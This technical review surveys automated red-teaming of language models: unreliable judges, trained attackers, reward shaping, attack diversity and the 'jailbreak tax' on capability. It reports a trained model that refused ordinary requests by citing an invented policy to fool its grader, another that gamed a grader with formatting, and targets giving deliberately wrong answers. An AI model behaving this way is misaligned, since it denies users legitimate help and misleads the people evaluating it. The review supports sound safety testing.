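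The judges' average accuracy was 57% according to the preprint's text and 53% according to a figure caption, compared with 50% for a coin flip. On replies to plain requests, the HarmBench classifier's accuracy ranged across target models from 45% for Llama-3.1-8B to 58% for a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model.

Changing the cut-off would not have helped much, because no cut-off works well when a judge can't reliably score harmful replies above harmless ones. For JailJudge, another of the four, Schwinn and colleagues measured how often a randomly chosen harmful reply scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. On Llama-3.1-8B, the result ranged from 48% to 64% depending on the attack, and random scores would give 50%.

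Combining judges also did not solve the problem. The judges' average scores had no clear relationship with the human ratings, and on several requests the judges agreed almost unanimously but were usually wrong. If four judges had independent false-alarm rates of 2%, all four would wrongly flag the same failure about once in six million cases. If they always made the same mistakes, all four would wrongly flag it in 2% of cases, and the extra judges would add nothing. Schwinn and colleagues tested for shared mistakes by selecting replies that every judge but one had got wrong or might have got wrong, and checking the remaining judge. Where all the others were wrong, three of the judges were right only 17% to 30% of the time.

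The audit also changed the ranking of attacks. Best-of-N is an attack that samples many variations of a request and succeeds if the judge flags any reply. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate until Schwinn and colleagues multiplied each attack's rate by the judge's precision, which left it with the lowest. This fits the example with 100 attempts, since Best-of-N depends on repeated sampling. Schwinn and colleagues recommend collecting several flagged replies per request instead of stopping at the first. At the example's precision of 4.3%, it would take 16 independent flags to have an even chance that at least one was correct.

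They also followed several attacks over the course of their search. Human-rated harm stayed roughly flat, and they suggest that the attacks may be exploiting quirks of the judges. The evidence for this is weak, because one would expect an attack that was learning to exploit the judges to raise their scores, and those did not rise consistently either. The paper's appendix has a simpler explanation. The attacks may mainly stop the model from refusing without making its replies more harmful, and the sample consisted largely of replies in which the model had already stopped refusing.

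The sample has this makeup because people labelled only replies that one automated judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged. Selecting replies this way can make judges look much less accurate than they are across all replies. In Wan and colleagues' data, matching refusal phrases agrees with the human labels on 97% of all 1,040 replies, but on only 60% of the 68 it flagged. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) used a wider mix of replies and found that Llama Guard 3 agreed with human raters on 94.8% of 97 replies, and that all five errors were false alarms.

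Near-chance accuracy therefore applies only to replies that have already passed one judge. These replies matter most for training because they earn the reward. Since the labels cover only these replies, they cannot show how many real successes the filtering judge missed, so the corrected success rates may be too low. The labels also measure how far a reply complied with the request, not whether its content was technically correct, so a reply that sounds harmful but is useless can still count as harmful.

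The preprint gives inconsistent figures for the number of labels and the shares of harmful and harmless replies, though one of its label counts, 6,642, also appears in the abstract of the conference version. The preprint is also inconsistent about whether PAIR, one of the attacks, gets feedback from a judge during its search. This second inconsistency affects how to interpret the results, because an attack cannot learn to exploit a judge whose scores it never receives.

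### How training can make a judge's errors more common

Repeated sampling accumulates the judge's errors on a fixed attack, while training changes the attack and can make those errors more frequent. In the example with a 0.1% success rate, about 22 of every 23 rewards go to failed attempts. If these false positives are equally likely for every attack, they only make the updates noisier. But training reinforces anything the attacker can influence that makes them more likely, such as the topic of the reply.

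Suppose attack A succeeds 5% of the time, and the judge has the same error rates as before. Its expected reward is 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.064. Attack B never succeeds, but 30% of the replies it elicits are of a kind the judge wrongly flags, so its expected reward is 0.30. Training on the score favours B. As the attacker switches from A to B, the judge's precision falls from 70% to zero, so any estimate of precision made before training no longer holds.

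In *When the Judge Gets Played*, Su (2026) describes finding a similar effect by accident while training models to answer factual questions. GPT-4o graded the answers by comparing them with known correct ones. In one of 16 training runs, the judge marked 31.3% of the model's answers to separate test questions as correct, but only 6.7% contained the right answer. The model had learned to use headings, bullet points and other formatting that the judge overrated. When GPT-4o graded the same answers five times, the results barely changed, so repeated grading would not have exposed the error. The other 15 runs looked normal, and Su did not see the problem again after switching to a much shorter grading prompt.

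In a controlled experiment on the same problem, Liu, Yu and colleagues treated a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the source of correct grades and trained smaller judges to imitate it. Some of the small judges gave a grade immediately, while others wrote out their reasoning first. The researchers then used each judge's grades to train chat models of 4 to 8 billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps.

With the non-reasoning judges, the chat models eventually earned close to the maximum reward, but their grades from gpt-oss-120b rose at first and then fell. Larger judges delayed this decline but did not prevent it. Rubrics written by gpt-oss-120b and a penalty for drifting away from the original model did not prevent it either. With the reasoning judges, the chat models' grades from gpt-oss-120b kept rising, most steeply after about 700 to 1,000 steps, but when the researchers read the outputs,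 they found that the higher grades were not a sign of success.

The best-performing model, based on Llama-3.1-8B, had learned to refuse ordinary requests, such as one for a short essay on good habits. It cited an invented policy that banned the request, then added an assessment approving its own refusal. The researchers inspected more than 100 outputs, and all of them followed this strategy. The researchers rewrote the instructions for gpt-oss-120b several times but failed to counter it. The strategy also worked on a separate benchmark with GPT-4.1 as the judge, where the model scored 89.6% in creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. The other two chat models did not do as well on that benchmark, so training against a reasoning judge does not always produce outputs that fool other judges.

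In this experiment, a judge's agreement with a better judge on a fixed set of replies was a poor guide to whether it was safe to use as the reward. A 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning scored 87.8 out of 100 for agreement with gpt-oss-120b, and a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 85.9. But training against the larger judge lowered the ratings gpt-oss-120b gave the trained models, while training against the smaller one raised them.

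In both studies, the model being trained wrote the text that the judge graded. An attacker has less control because it can influence the graded reply only through the target, and it may never find an input that reliably makes the target produce such text. An attacker can more easily exploit simpler judging errors, such as the off-target credit that Liu, Kemik and colleagues describe in tests of a bank's guardrails.

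### A trained attacker that held up under a second judge

Training on an imperfect judge can still produce an attacker that finds real failures. Guo and colleagues trained theirs on verdicts from HarmAug-Guard, a classifier that wrongly flagged 27% of the harmless prompts in one benchmark and 7.2% in another. For testing, they used GPT-4o as the judge instead and counted only replies that received its highest grade, 5 out of 5.

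Judged by GPT-4o, the attacker succeeded on an average of 81.5% of requests across 12 target models, all larger than the one it had trained against. Before reinforcement learning, when it had only learned to imitate example attacks, it succeeded on about 37%. Against Claude 4 Sonnet, the rate rose from 1.5% to 71%. If the attacker had only learned to exploit HarmAug-Guard's errors, its success rate under GPT-4o would not have risen this much unless the two judges made the same mistakes.

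Three of the authors also graded 132 replies from 30 randomly chosen conversations. Their agreement with GPT-4o had a Cohen's kappa of 0.747, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement this high would be unlikely if most of the top grades were wrong. But the sample included replies from every turn, so agreement on plain refusals raises the figure, and kappa does not measure how often the top grade was correct. Outside raters would also have been a stronger check.

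Part of the explanation may be that the training did not rely on the judge alone. A separate classifier discarded conversations that had drifted from the goal, which removed one way to earn false rewards. In smaller training runs, removing this filter lowered the success rate against Llama-3.1-8B from 71.5% to 61.5%.

The result is good evidence that the attacker learned to get targets to comply with harmful requests. It is weaker evidence about how useful the replies were, because GPT-4o graded compliance and most targets were limited to 150 tokens per reply.

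## Extra rewards added to a verified outcome

Software can check some attacks without a judge. If the target is an agent that can send emails or transfer money, its action log shows whether it did something forbidden. In a harmless version, the target has a calculator and instructions not to use it, and an attack succeeds if the log records a calculation of 17 × 24. This base reward is sound but still sparse, so a tester may want to add a judge's graded score to it. Ng and colleagues' theorem does not cover that score if it is added directly rather than as a difference in potential.

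### A coherence bonus that helped

Nellessen and Kachman (2026), in *David vs. Goliath*, trained an attacker against an agent with access to tools in a simulated environment. Leaving out a few penalties, the reward is

reward = success + coherence

Success is 1 if the environment confirms that the agent carried out the forbidden action, and 0 otherwise. Coherence is a judge's rating, from 0 to 1, of how logically consistent the attack is as a strategy, regardless of whether it succeeds. The penalties multiply this sum. A refusal halves it, a target that ends the conversation cuts it to 40%, and gibberish can cut it to a tenth.

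With the coherence bonus, the attacker succeeded in 67.0% of attempts on 41 held-out tasks. Without it, the attacker succeeded in 58.5%, and its success rate levelled off earlier in training. Removing the bonus also lowered the average chance of solving a task within ten attempts from 80.4% to 63.6%. These figures count successes verified by the environment, so the judge's errors cannot have inflated them.

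The attacker with the bonus also trained on conversations of up to three messages, while the other trained on single messages. Nellessen and Kachman argue that this difference should not affect the result, because the two kinds of training performed similarly in a separate comparison. But in that comparison, success peaked at 77.4% for conversations and 73.1% for single messages, a gap about half the size of the 8.5 points they attribute to the bonus. The bonus probably helped, but perhaps by less than 8.5 points.

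The sparse reward was also easier to learn from than it would be against a well-defended target. The untrained attacker already succeeded on the training tasks 6% to 20% of the time, and the attacker made 16 attempts per prompt. At those rates, between 63% and 97% of the groups of 16 attempts contain at least one success. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about targets as hard to attack as GPT-5.6-Luna.

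### How the sum can reverse a ranking

Without the penalties, every success earns at least 1 and every failure at most 1, so a failed attempt never earns more than a successful one. But training favours the attack with the higher average reward, which may not be the one that succeeds more often.

| Attack | Success rate | Mean coherence | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| B | 30% | 0.9 | 1.2 |

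Attack A gets the target to use its calculator twice as often as attack B, but training on the sum of the success and coherence rewards favours B. B scores 0.3 lower on success but 0.5 higher on coherence, so its total is higher.

Even for single attempts, the penalties can make a failure score higher than a success. Suppose the target refuses at first and then uses the calculator. With a coherence of 0.4, this success earns (1 + 0.4) × 0.5 = 0.7. A failed attack with a coherence of 0.9 earns 0.9 if the target changes the subject without refusing.

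### How small the bonus has to be

A tester can prevent such reversals by multiplying the bonus by a small enough weight w. Suppose one attack's success rate is higher than another's by d. Let b be the range of the bonus, meaning its highest possible value minus its lowest. In the worst case, the more successful attack always gets the lowest bonus and the other always gets the highest. Its lead in total reward is then d − wb, which is positive as long as

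w < d/b

The tester has to decide what difference in success matters. If it is five percentage points and the bonus runs from 0 to 1, the weight must stay below 0.05 to guarantee that the bonus cannot outweigh that difference. A weight of 1, as in *David vs. Goliath*, gives no such guarantee for any difference, because two success rates cannot differ by more than 1. Any weight below 0.3 keeps attack A ahead of attack B whatever their coherence, and with the coherence scores in the table, A stays ahead up to a weight of 0.6.

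By the same calculation, even if the tester gets d wrong, the attack with the highest total reward has a success rate at most wb below the best available.

The range has to cover the total bonus over the whole episode. If the attacker can receive a bonus of 0 to 1 on each of five turns, the total runs from 0 to 5, and the limit on the weight falls from 0.05 to 0.01. The one-time bonuses for reaching a similarity threshold don't add up across turns in this way.

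The rule assumes that training maximises the plain sum of the rewards, but group-relative updates usually also divide by the group's standard deviation. If all twelve attacks in a group fail, their rewards differ only in the bonus. A weight of 0.05 shrinks those differences and the standard deviation equally, so the update is the same as with a weight of 1. The attacker can therefore learn from failures even when the weight is very small. But when successes are rare, a small weight no longer keeps the bonus secondary to success. If attacks succeed one time in a thousand, nearly all groups of twelve contain only failures, and those groups train the attacker on the bonus at full strength.

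Adding a constant to the standard deviation restores some of the protection. If the coherence ratings in a group of failures have a standard deviation of 0.2 and the constant is 0.1, an attack one standard deviation above the mean gets a value of 0.2/0.3 = 0.67 when coherence has a weight of 1, and 0.01/0.11 = 0.09 when the weight is 0.05. Removing the division restores the plain sum.

*Learning to Attack and Defend* goes further and standardises each kind of reward separately before applying the weights. This stops a reward that varies a lot from dominating one that varies little, and the judge's grade of the attacker's message can guide training while successes are still scarce. However, the effective w in the rule is then the weight in the settings times the standard deviation of success, divided by that of the bonus. With one success in twelve, the standard deviation of success is 0.28.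 If the bonus's is 0.1, a weight of 0.3 in the settings acts like a w of about 0.83.

### Why an unsafe bonus can still help

The rule guards against cases where success and the bonus conflict. If the more successful attack is also the more coherent one, the sum of the success reward and the coherence bonus ranks the two attacks correctly at any weight. Success and coherence plausibly go together early in training, since a garbled message is unlikely to get an agent to perform one particular action.

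A bonus can also lose its influence as the attacker improves. Once every attack on a goal scores 0.9 for coherence, subtracting the group's mean reward during the update cancels the bonus, and the attacks' rewards differ only by success. The bonus does harm if the attacker must become less coherent to raise its success rate further.

Even then, the bonus may help the tester. If the attack that earns the most reward with the bonus is five points short of the true best, the bonus is still useful when the attacker would otherwise stop improving ten points short.

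### Fading the bonus out

A tester can also use a bonus early in training and then remove it. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, developed such a method after finding a flaw in an earlier one. The earlier method turned arbitrary advice into a potential for each state and action, which the agent learned during training. This could change the best policy even when all potentials started at zero, which the method's designers had believed would preserve it. The amount left over when the bonuses are summed is the action's current potential, which soon stops being zero. On a grid of four squares, with advice to move away from the goal, agents using this method did not learn the shortest path. Correcting for the current potential preserved the best policy, but then even good advice slowed learning.

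Their replacement, *policy-invariant explicit shaping*, leaves the reward unchanged. The agent learns one value for each action from the base reward, Q, and another from the advice, A. It then picks the action with the highest

Q + ξA

The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by a fixed amount after every episode until it reaches 0. After that, the agent relies on Q alone, so it can still find the best policy if enough training remains. In the tests, agents with bad advice eventually learned the shortest path. Agents with good advice learned faster than agents without any, on a larger grid and when balancing a pole on a cart.

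How quickly to fade out the advice depends on its quality. On the small grid, fading over 5 episodes worked best for bad advice and fading over 50 worked best for good advice. Behboudian and colleagues knew which advice was good, but a tester often does not know how far to trust a judge's ratings.

An attacker that keeps no table of values can fade the bonus by lowering its weight in the reward. If the weight falls steadily from 1 to 0, attack B earns more than A until the weight reaches 0.6, and A earns more after that. This helps only if the attacker still tries A occasionally, because otherwise it has no successes with A to reinforce.

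Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, found another problem with fading. They trained agents on Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which points are so rare that agents need a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. They faded this bonus to zero by halfway through training. The agents did well at first, but their scores dropped sharply as the bonus approached zero and never recovered.

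Their alternative keeps the bonus and corrects it only where it would change which actions look better than the agent's current policy. The agent estimates the base reward and the bonus separately. If an action is worse than the current policy under the base reward but the bonus makes it look at least as good, the method subtracts just enough to make it look slightly worse again. If an action is at least as good under the base reward but the bonus makes it look worse, the method adds just enough to make up the difference.

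Suppose A is the current policy, B is the alternative, and the bonus weight is 1. B's total of 1.2 exceeds A's 1.0 even though B succeeds less often, so the method subtracts slightly more than 0.2 from B's bonus. Unlike potential-based shaping, this can leave different actions with different total bonuses. The method does not contradict the converse of the theorem, because its correction depends on the particular task's base reward.

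The proof requires accurate estimates of both kinds of value, and it assumes that training does not settle on a policy when changing one action in one state would be clearly better. Estimates are poor early in training, so Forbes and colleagues tried a version that phases in the correction. This version scored highest and beat the uncorrected bonus by a statistically significant margin in 20 runs of each.

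Potential-based versions of the bonus did worse than the uncorrected one. Some gave the agent bonuses throughout the game, then subtracted their discounted total on the last step, scaled up to undo the discount. With γ = 0.99 and 1,000 steps, the scaling factor is about 23,000, and the resulting penalty stopped the agents from learning. For a five-turn attack, the factor is only 1.04. The correction may be harder to transfer to attackers than the potential-based versions because it needs separate value estimates, which group-relative training does not provide.

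### When the best attack is not enough

All these methods keep the policy with the highest base reward optimal, but a tester usually wants to find many different weaknesses. One attack might succeed 62% of the time, and another that exploits a different weakness 52% of the time. The optimal policy never uses the second attack, so engineers who fix the first weakness learn nothing about the other.

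*Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) measured how quickly this happens when success is the only reward. In each iteration, the attacker wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 goals, and a classifier marked each attack a success or failure. The classifier is itself a judge, so the outcome was not verified the way a tool call can be.

The experiment had three arms. In the first, the target also trained, with an update after every second attacker iteration. In the second, the target stayed fixed. The third was like the first, but the attacker learned at half the rate. Tava measured diversity by the average distance between the embeddings of attacks on the same goal, as a fraction of its value before training. The success rates in the table are against the original target.

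| | Target also trains | Target fixed | Half learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity after 12 iterations | 0.891 | 0.496 | 0.995 |
| Diversity after 24 iterations | 0.552 | 0.519 | 0.705 |
| Success after 12 iterations | 50.0% | 61.1% | 16.3% |
| Success after 24 iterations | 83.7% | 67.3% | 53.4% |

Training the target delayed the narrowing by about six iterations but did not prevent it. Part of the advantage of the lower learning rate comes from slower progress. When between 50% and 60% of attacks succeeded, average diversity was 0.87 with a target that was also being trained, 0.64 with a fixed target and 0.71 with the lower learning rate.

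The attacker discarded attacks that still worked. In the first arm, more than 80% of attacks in the last four iterations began with the same four words. Over the last six iterations, attacks with the most common opening succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 52% for the others.

Tava suggests that the reward may have made the attacks less varied. In three earlier runs, the successful attacks were more alike than the full set of attacks at all 72 updates, so each update reinforced a narrower set than the attacker had written. New attacks that resembled earlier successes also succeeded 10 to 15 percentage points more often than the rest. These results fit the explanation, but Tava did not test it by changing the reward.

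Each arm had only one run, and chance differences between runs were large early on. The first two arms had identical settings for two iterations and already differed in diversity by 0.16. No human or second judge checked the successes, so the attacker may partly have converged on attacks that draw replies the classifier overrates. Attacks also grew longer during training, which explains some of the fall in diversity. After adjusting for length, the final diversity values were 0.68, 0.57 and 0.84.

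Success rose before diversity fell. After eight iterations against the training target, 92% of the goals had at least one successful attack out of eight, and diversity was still above its starting value. A tester who saves earlier versions of the attacker can go back to one from this period.

*Learning to Attack and Defend* also reports that group-relative training makes attacks more alike. Two existing techniques for keeping a model's choices varied did not solve the problem.

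### Paying for novelty

A novelty bonus is meant to change the objective. Zheng and colleagues compare five attackers trained with the same method. One has no bonus, and they explain that such an attacker finds a few high-scoring patterns and repeats them. The other four add a weighted novelty bonus to the judge's score.

| Method | What earns the novelty bonus | Separate limit on gibberish |
|---|---|---|
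| RPPO | no bonus | no |
| TDiv | attacks that produce varied replies | no |
| CRT | attacks unlike earlier attacks | no |
| DiveR-CT | attacks unlike earlier attacks | yes |
| CALM | each token that leads to rarely seen text | yes |

For CRT, the bonus is the negative of the attack's cosine similarity to a sample of earlier attacks. Suppose the common attack succeeds 62% of the time and has an average similarity of 0.9 to earlier attacks, while the alternative succeeds 52% of the time and has a similarity of 0.7. With a novelty weight of λ (lambda), the alternative earns more if

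0.52 − 0.7λ > 0.62 − 0.9λ

or λ > 0.5. The safe-weight rule now works in reverse, because the bonus has to be large enough to outweigh a difference in success. As the alternative becomes more common, its similarity to earlier attacks rises and its bonus shrinks, which can keep the attacker switching between the two.

The weight λ can also be too large. Random text that never succeeds and has a similarity of 0 to everything earns a reward of 0, so once λ exceeds 0.52/0.7, or about 0.74, it earns more than either working attack.

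This is why a limit on gibberish is useful. DiveR-CT and CALM raise the weight of the gibberish penalty while the attacker exceeds the limit and lower it once the attacker is back within it. Zheng and colleagues found that methods with such a limit balanced harm and readability better than CRT, which adds a reward for readable text. Bonuses for individual tokens worked about as well as bonuses for whole attacks. But the attacker and target were both GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and attacks were at most ten tokens long, so the ranking may not hold for current models.

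Another option is to reward novelty only when an attack succeeds, so that random text receives no novelty bonus, whatever the bonus's weight. Zheng and colleagues do something similar in their evaluation, where they multiply each attack's harm score by its diversity score. In training, such a bonus would be as sparse as successful attacks.

How a bonus measures novelty matters as much as how heavily it is weighted. In Tava's experiment, the distance between embeddings fell by about half in two arms, but a measure based on shared three-word sequences hardly changed. Attacks on the same goal shared few such sequences from the start, so a bonus for new wording would have given nearly all of them the same reward and done little to stop the narrowing.

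Fading also makes less sense for a novelty bonus than for a coherence bonus, because the tester wants variety in the final attacker. Removing the bonus would bring back the incentive to repeat whichever attack works best.

### Variety from a moving target

Self-play could produce variety without paying for it, because an attack loses its value once the target learns to resist it. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) train a single model as both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a harmful or harmless request, and the defender answers it. The attacker's reward is the sum of four terms, each positive or negative:

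- **Harm:** positive if the defender's reply is harmful.
- **Refusal:** positive if the defender refuses a harmless request or fails to refuse a harmful one.
- **Format:** positive if the attacker keeps its private reasoning separate from its message.
- **Faithfulness:** positive if a classifier gives the rewritten request the same label, harmful or harmless, as the original.

None of these terms rewards novelty. The faithfulness term discourages the attacker from turning a harmful request into a harmless one, but because the terms are added together, gains on other terms can offset the loss. If the faithfulness term has half the weight of the harm term, and refusals are equally likely either way, an unfaithful rewrite increases the expected reward whenever it raises the chance of a harmful reply by more than 50 percentage points. GPT-Red prevents this by giving invalid attacks a reward of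 0. The faithfulness term also checks only whether the request is still labeled harmful, so the attacker can switch to a different harmful request without losing reward.

The self-play attacks were 17.8% more diverse, measured by embedding similarity, than those of an attacker trained against a fixed defender. When GPT-4o sorted the attacks into 35 tactics, a single tactic accounted for 86.3% of the attacks from the attacker with a fixed defender, while no tactic accounted for more than 30% of the self-play attacks.

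This is a more hopeful result than Tava's, where training the target only delayed the narrowing. The schedules may explain part of the difference. Tava's target received about 12 small training steps after every second attacker iteration, while in self-play the shared model learns both roles continuously. But training the target was not enough by itself to keep attacks diverse in the self-play study either. When Liu, Jiang and colleagues removed the private reasoning that precedes each message, self-play produced the least diverse attacks of the methods compared.

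## Attacks that end the refusal but elicit little capability

A tester learns little about real danger from a varied set of attacks if none of the replies would help an adversary. An *empty jailbreak* is an attack that ends the refusal but produces a reply that is of little use for the harmful request. The term comes from *A STRONGREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024), which begins with a typical case. An earlier paper had reported that translating requests into Scots Gaelic worked against GPT-4 43% of the time, and gave as its example a truncated reply that seemed to explain how to make a bomb. Souly and colleagues repeated the attack and read the full replies, which were mostly vacuous or incoherent and contained nothing usable about explosives.

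### Why a reply can be empty

Suppose an attack gets the arithmetic target to answer, but its answer to 17 × 24 isn't 408. The attack may have garbled the question. If the attacker rewrote it as 17 × 42, even a correct answer would be useless. The attack may also have disguised the question so heavily that the target couldn't work out what it was.

Another possibility is that the target understood the question but made a mistake because it also had to deal with everything the attack added. In an example from Nikolić and colleagues, a model had to find the difference between two workers' earnings, which was 20 kilograms of goods. Under attack, the model wrote a detailed solution but applied some of the pay rises to the wrong shipments and answered 7.

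Finally, the target may deliberately give a wrong answer to a problem it can solve, so that the reply looks compliant but is useless. Researchers call this *strategic dishonesty*.

Simple scorers count all of these as successes. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) uses a language model as its main judge, with a separate label for targets too confused to answer. For comparison, it also applies a rule that counts a reply as a refusal if it contains a refusal phrase or has fewer than 50 characters, and as a success otherwise. Under that rule, a two-sentence reply saying that the target can't read the message would count as a success unless it contained a refusal phrase.

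The remedy depends on the cause. An attacker can learn to stop garbling the task, and a more capable target handles the extra burden better, but neither helps when the target makes errors deliberately.

### Scoring what the reply contains

StrongREJECT, the benchmark that Souly and colleagues built, consists of 313 forbidden requests and a scoring method. A judge model decides whether the target refused, then grades the reply from 1 to 5 for how specific and how convincing it is. The software rescales both grades to run from 0 to 1 and computes

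score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A reply with a 4 for specificity and a 5 for convincingness gets (0.75 + 1)/2 = 0.875. A rambling chat about the history of multiplication might get a 1 and a 3, for a score of 0.25. A refusal always gets 0.

To validate StrongREJECT, Souly and colleagues paid five people to rate 1,361 replies from four models under 17 attacks, and took the median rating of each reply. On a scale from 0 to 1, StrongREJECT's scores averaged 0.01 higher than the human ratings, while a search for refusal phrases overstated success by 0.48. The HarmBench classifier did nearly as well as StrongREJECT.

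The search for refusal phrases also ranked the attacks badly. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, its ranking had a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. StrongREJECT's ranking had a correlation of 0.85. An attacker rewarded for avoiding refusal phrases against that model would therefore tend to learn the attacks that people found less useful.

When Souly and colleagues scored 37 attacks on the full set of requests, only six averaged above 0.3 on GPT-4o. But an adversary who tried every attack and kept the best reply to each request would have averaged 0.95, so the low scores of individual attacks don't show that the model was safe.

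The scoring method can reward a reply that is specific and convincing but incorrect. Souly and colleagues limited this problem by choosing requests that someone with internet access could answer well in under an hour, so their raters could recognise a bad answer. When a request requires expertise, the raters and the judge may both miss errors.

### Attacking a model that is already willing

A low score can mean that the target refused or that it was unable to give a useful answer. To separate the two, Souly and colleagues used each attack to modify harmful requests and sent them to Dolphin, a version of the open model Mixtral without safety training, which answers such requests even without an attack. Differences between attacks then reflect their effect on the model's ability. They also applied the attacks to 171 harmless questions from MMLU, a standard multiple-choice test, and gave these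 to GPT-4o, which would not normally refuse them.

In both experiments, the attacks that most often ended refusals in safety-trained models tended to produce the worst answers. Souly and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks generally make models less capable, and that this explains why earlier scorers overstated success.

The drop in exam scores is solid evidence because the questions have known answers. The link between ending refusals and losing capability is less certain because Souly and colleagues measured refusals by searching for phrases. A model that can't understand a request seldom gives a standard refusal, so an attack that garbles everything appears very effective at ending refusals. This could account for part of the correlation.

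### The jailbreak tax

Dolphin's replies could not be checked against an answer key, and GPT-4o would not have refused the exam questions even without an attack. The setup behind the arithmetic example avoids both problems because the model refuses questions that have known answers.

Nikolić and colleagues produced the refusals in three ways. They instructed models not to answer. They also trained LLaMA models on examples of refusals, after which the 70-billion-parameter version refused 95.5% of grade-school mathematics problems. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they relied on the model's existing safety training. They had GPT-4o reword the problems to be about bombs or drug trafficking, and Haiku refused 92.8% of them. The baseline used versions of the same problems about unicorns and magic potions, so that the odd subject matter couldn't explain a drop in accuracy.

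With the willing model's accuracy as the baseline, the jailbreak tax is

tax = (baseline accuracy − accuracy under attack) / baseline accuracy

If baseline accuracy is 90% and the attacked model gets 45% right, the tax is 50%. Accuracy under attack is measured only on successful attacks, so an attack that rarely works can still have a low tax.

The paper's equation counts any reply that isn't a refusal as a success, but its text on scoring requires the correct answer in a set format. If success required a correct answer, accuracy among the successes would always be 100%. LLaMA 3.1 70B's baseline accuracy on grade-school problems is 93.9%, so every attack in that setting would have a tax of (0.939 − 1)/0.939, or about −6.5%. The reported taxes are positive and large, so the calculation must have counted non-refusals as successes.

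The loss in accuracy, or tax, ranged from almost nothing to 92%. Reversing the instruction not to answer restored full accuracy, which shows that the refusals had not damaged the model. Filling the prompt with many examples of compliant answers also caused little loss. The largest loss came from PAIR, which uses a language model to revise its prompts and reduced LLaMA 3.1 70B's accuracy on grade-school problems to about 8%. Against Claude 3.5 Haiku, PAIR and a related attack called TAP got answers more than 99% of the time, and the largest loss from any attack on that model was 26%.

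An attack's success rate had no clear relationship to its tax. Some attacks with similar success rates had very different taxes, so a tester can't use how often an attack ends the refusal to infer how much capability it preserves. Harder problems didn't consistently bring a higher tax either. PAIR removed more than 80% of the model's accuracy on the hardest competition problems, and even more on the grade-school ones.

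Multiple-choice tests understate the loss because a model can guess some answers correctly. Nikolić and colleagues also used four-choice biosecurity questions, on which LLaMA 3.1 70B had a baseline accuracy of 79.2%. A model that had lost all its knowledge and was guessing would still average 25%, so its measured tax would be only 68%.

PAIR's result seems to contradict Souly and colleagues, who rank it among the most effective attacks. Differences between the models may explain some of this, but the two studies also measure different things. StrongREJECT gives credit for specific and convincing text on subjects that require only ordinary knowledge. On a mathematics problem, a well-written solution with the wrong answer gets no credit. PAIR may be good at getting fluent, relevant replies but bad at preserving the exact details of a problem, even though Nikolić and colleagues told its attacker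 model not to change the question.

### More capable targets lose less

*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that developers can take less and less comfort from older results suggesting that jailbreaks make models somewhat less capable. The researchers tested 28 jailbreaks on Claude models of increasing capability, using five sets of multiple-choice science questions, mostly in biology. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced testers who had attacked deployed safeguards, whereas earlier studies mainly used published academic attacks.

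They measured the loss with the same formula as the jailbreak tax. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking for the answer and kept the best result, as a real adversary would, and they did the same for the baseline. Across all jailbreaks and question sets, Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy (20.4 percentage points), while Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking effort lost 7.7% (7.1 points).

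The table shows accuracy without a jailbreak and average accuracy with one. The second column shows how many percentage points the models gain on average by reasoning before they answer. Zhu and colleagues use this gain to measure how much reasoning a set requires.

| Question set | Gain from reasoning | Haiku 4.5 | Loss | Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP Bio | 1 | 82.2% → 55.1% | 33% | 89.9% → 87.8% | 2% |
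| ProtocolQA | 7 | 53.7% → 37.5% | 30% | 66.7% → 66.7% | 0% |
| VCT Text | 7 | 47.9% → 32.7% | 32% | 71.9% → 67.4% | 6% |
| CloningScenarios | 17 | 57.6% → 39.7% | 31% | 97.0% → 73.2% | 25% |
| GPQA Diamond | 25 | 64.6% → 39.1% | 39% | 92.4% → 87.3% | 6% |

Most of Opus 4.6's remaining loss comes from CloningScenarios. Without it, the average would be about 3.5%. The baseline scores on this set are all multiples of 1/33, so it probably has only 33 questions, each worth three percentage points, and its figures are less precise than the others.

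Correcting for guessing widens the gap between the models. On WMDP Bio, where guessing gives 25% accuracy, Haiku 4.5 loses 47% of its accuracy above chance and Opus 4.6 loses 3%.

The causes of empty replies partly explain this. Of the 28 jailbreaks, 19 disguise the request in a code. Zhu and colleagues examined transcripts from three of the models and found that accuracy depended strongly on whether the model had decoded the question, and that Opus 4.5 could read codes that Haiku 4.5 could not. Weaker models often can't decode the task, so they lose about the same share of accuracy on every question set. Stronger models can read the question and lose accuracy mainly on sets that require reasoning. Across all models, the average loss was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond and 12.0% on WMDP Bio. The researchers call this pattern only suggestive, because there are just five question sets and they differ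 in other ways too.

Nikolić and colleagues had found that the tax was no lower for larger models. They compared three LLaMA models, and without an attack the largest was only slightly better than the middle one on grade-school problems (95.1% versus 93.9%). The attacks also differed. Zhu and colleagues used fixed templates that leave the question recoverable, while PAIR and TAP have a language model rewrite the prompt, which can lose information. If the rewrite changes 17 × 24 to 17 × 42, no target can recover the original question, however capable it is. Greater capability should therefore reduce some kinds of tax but not others.

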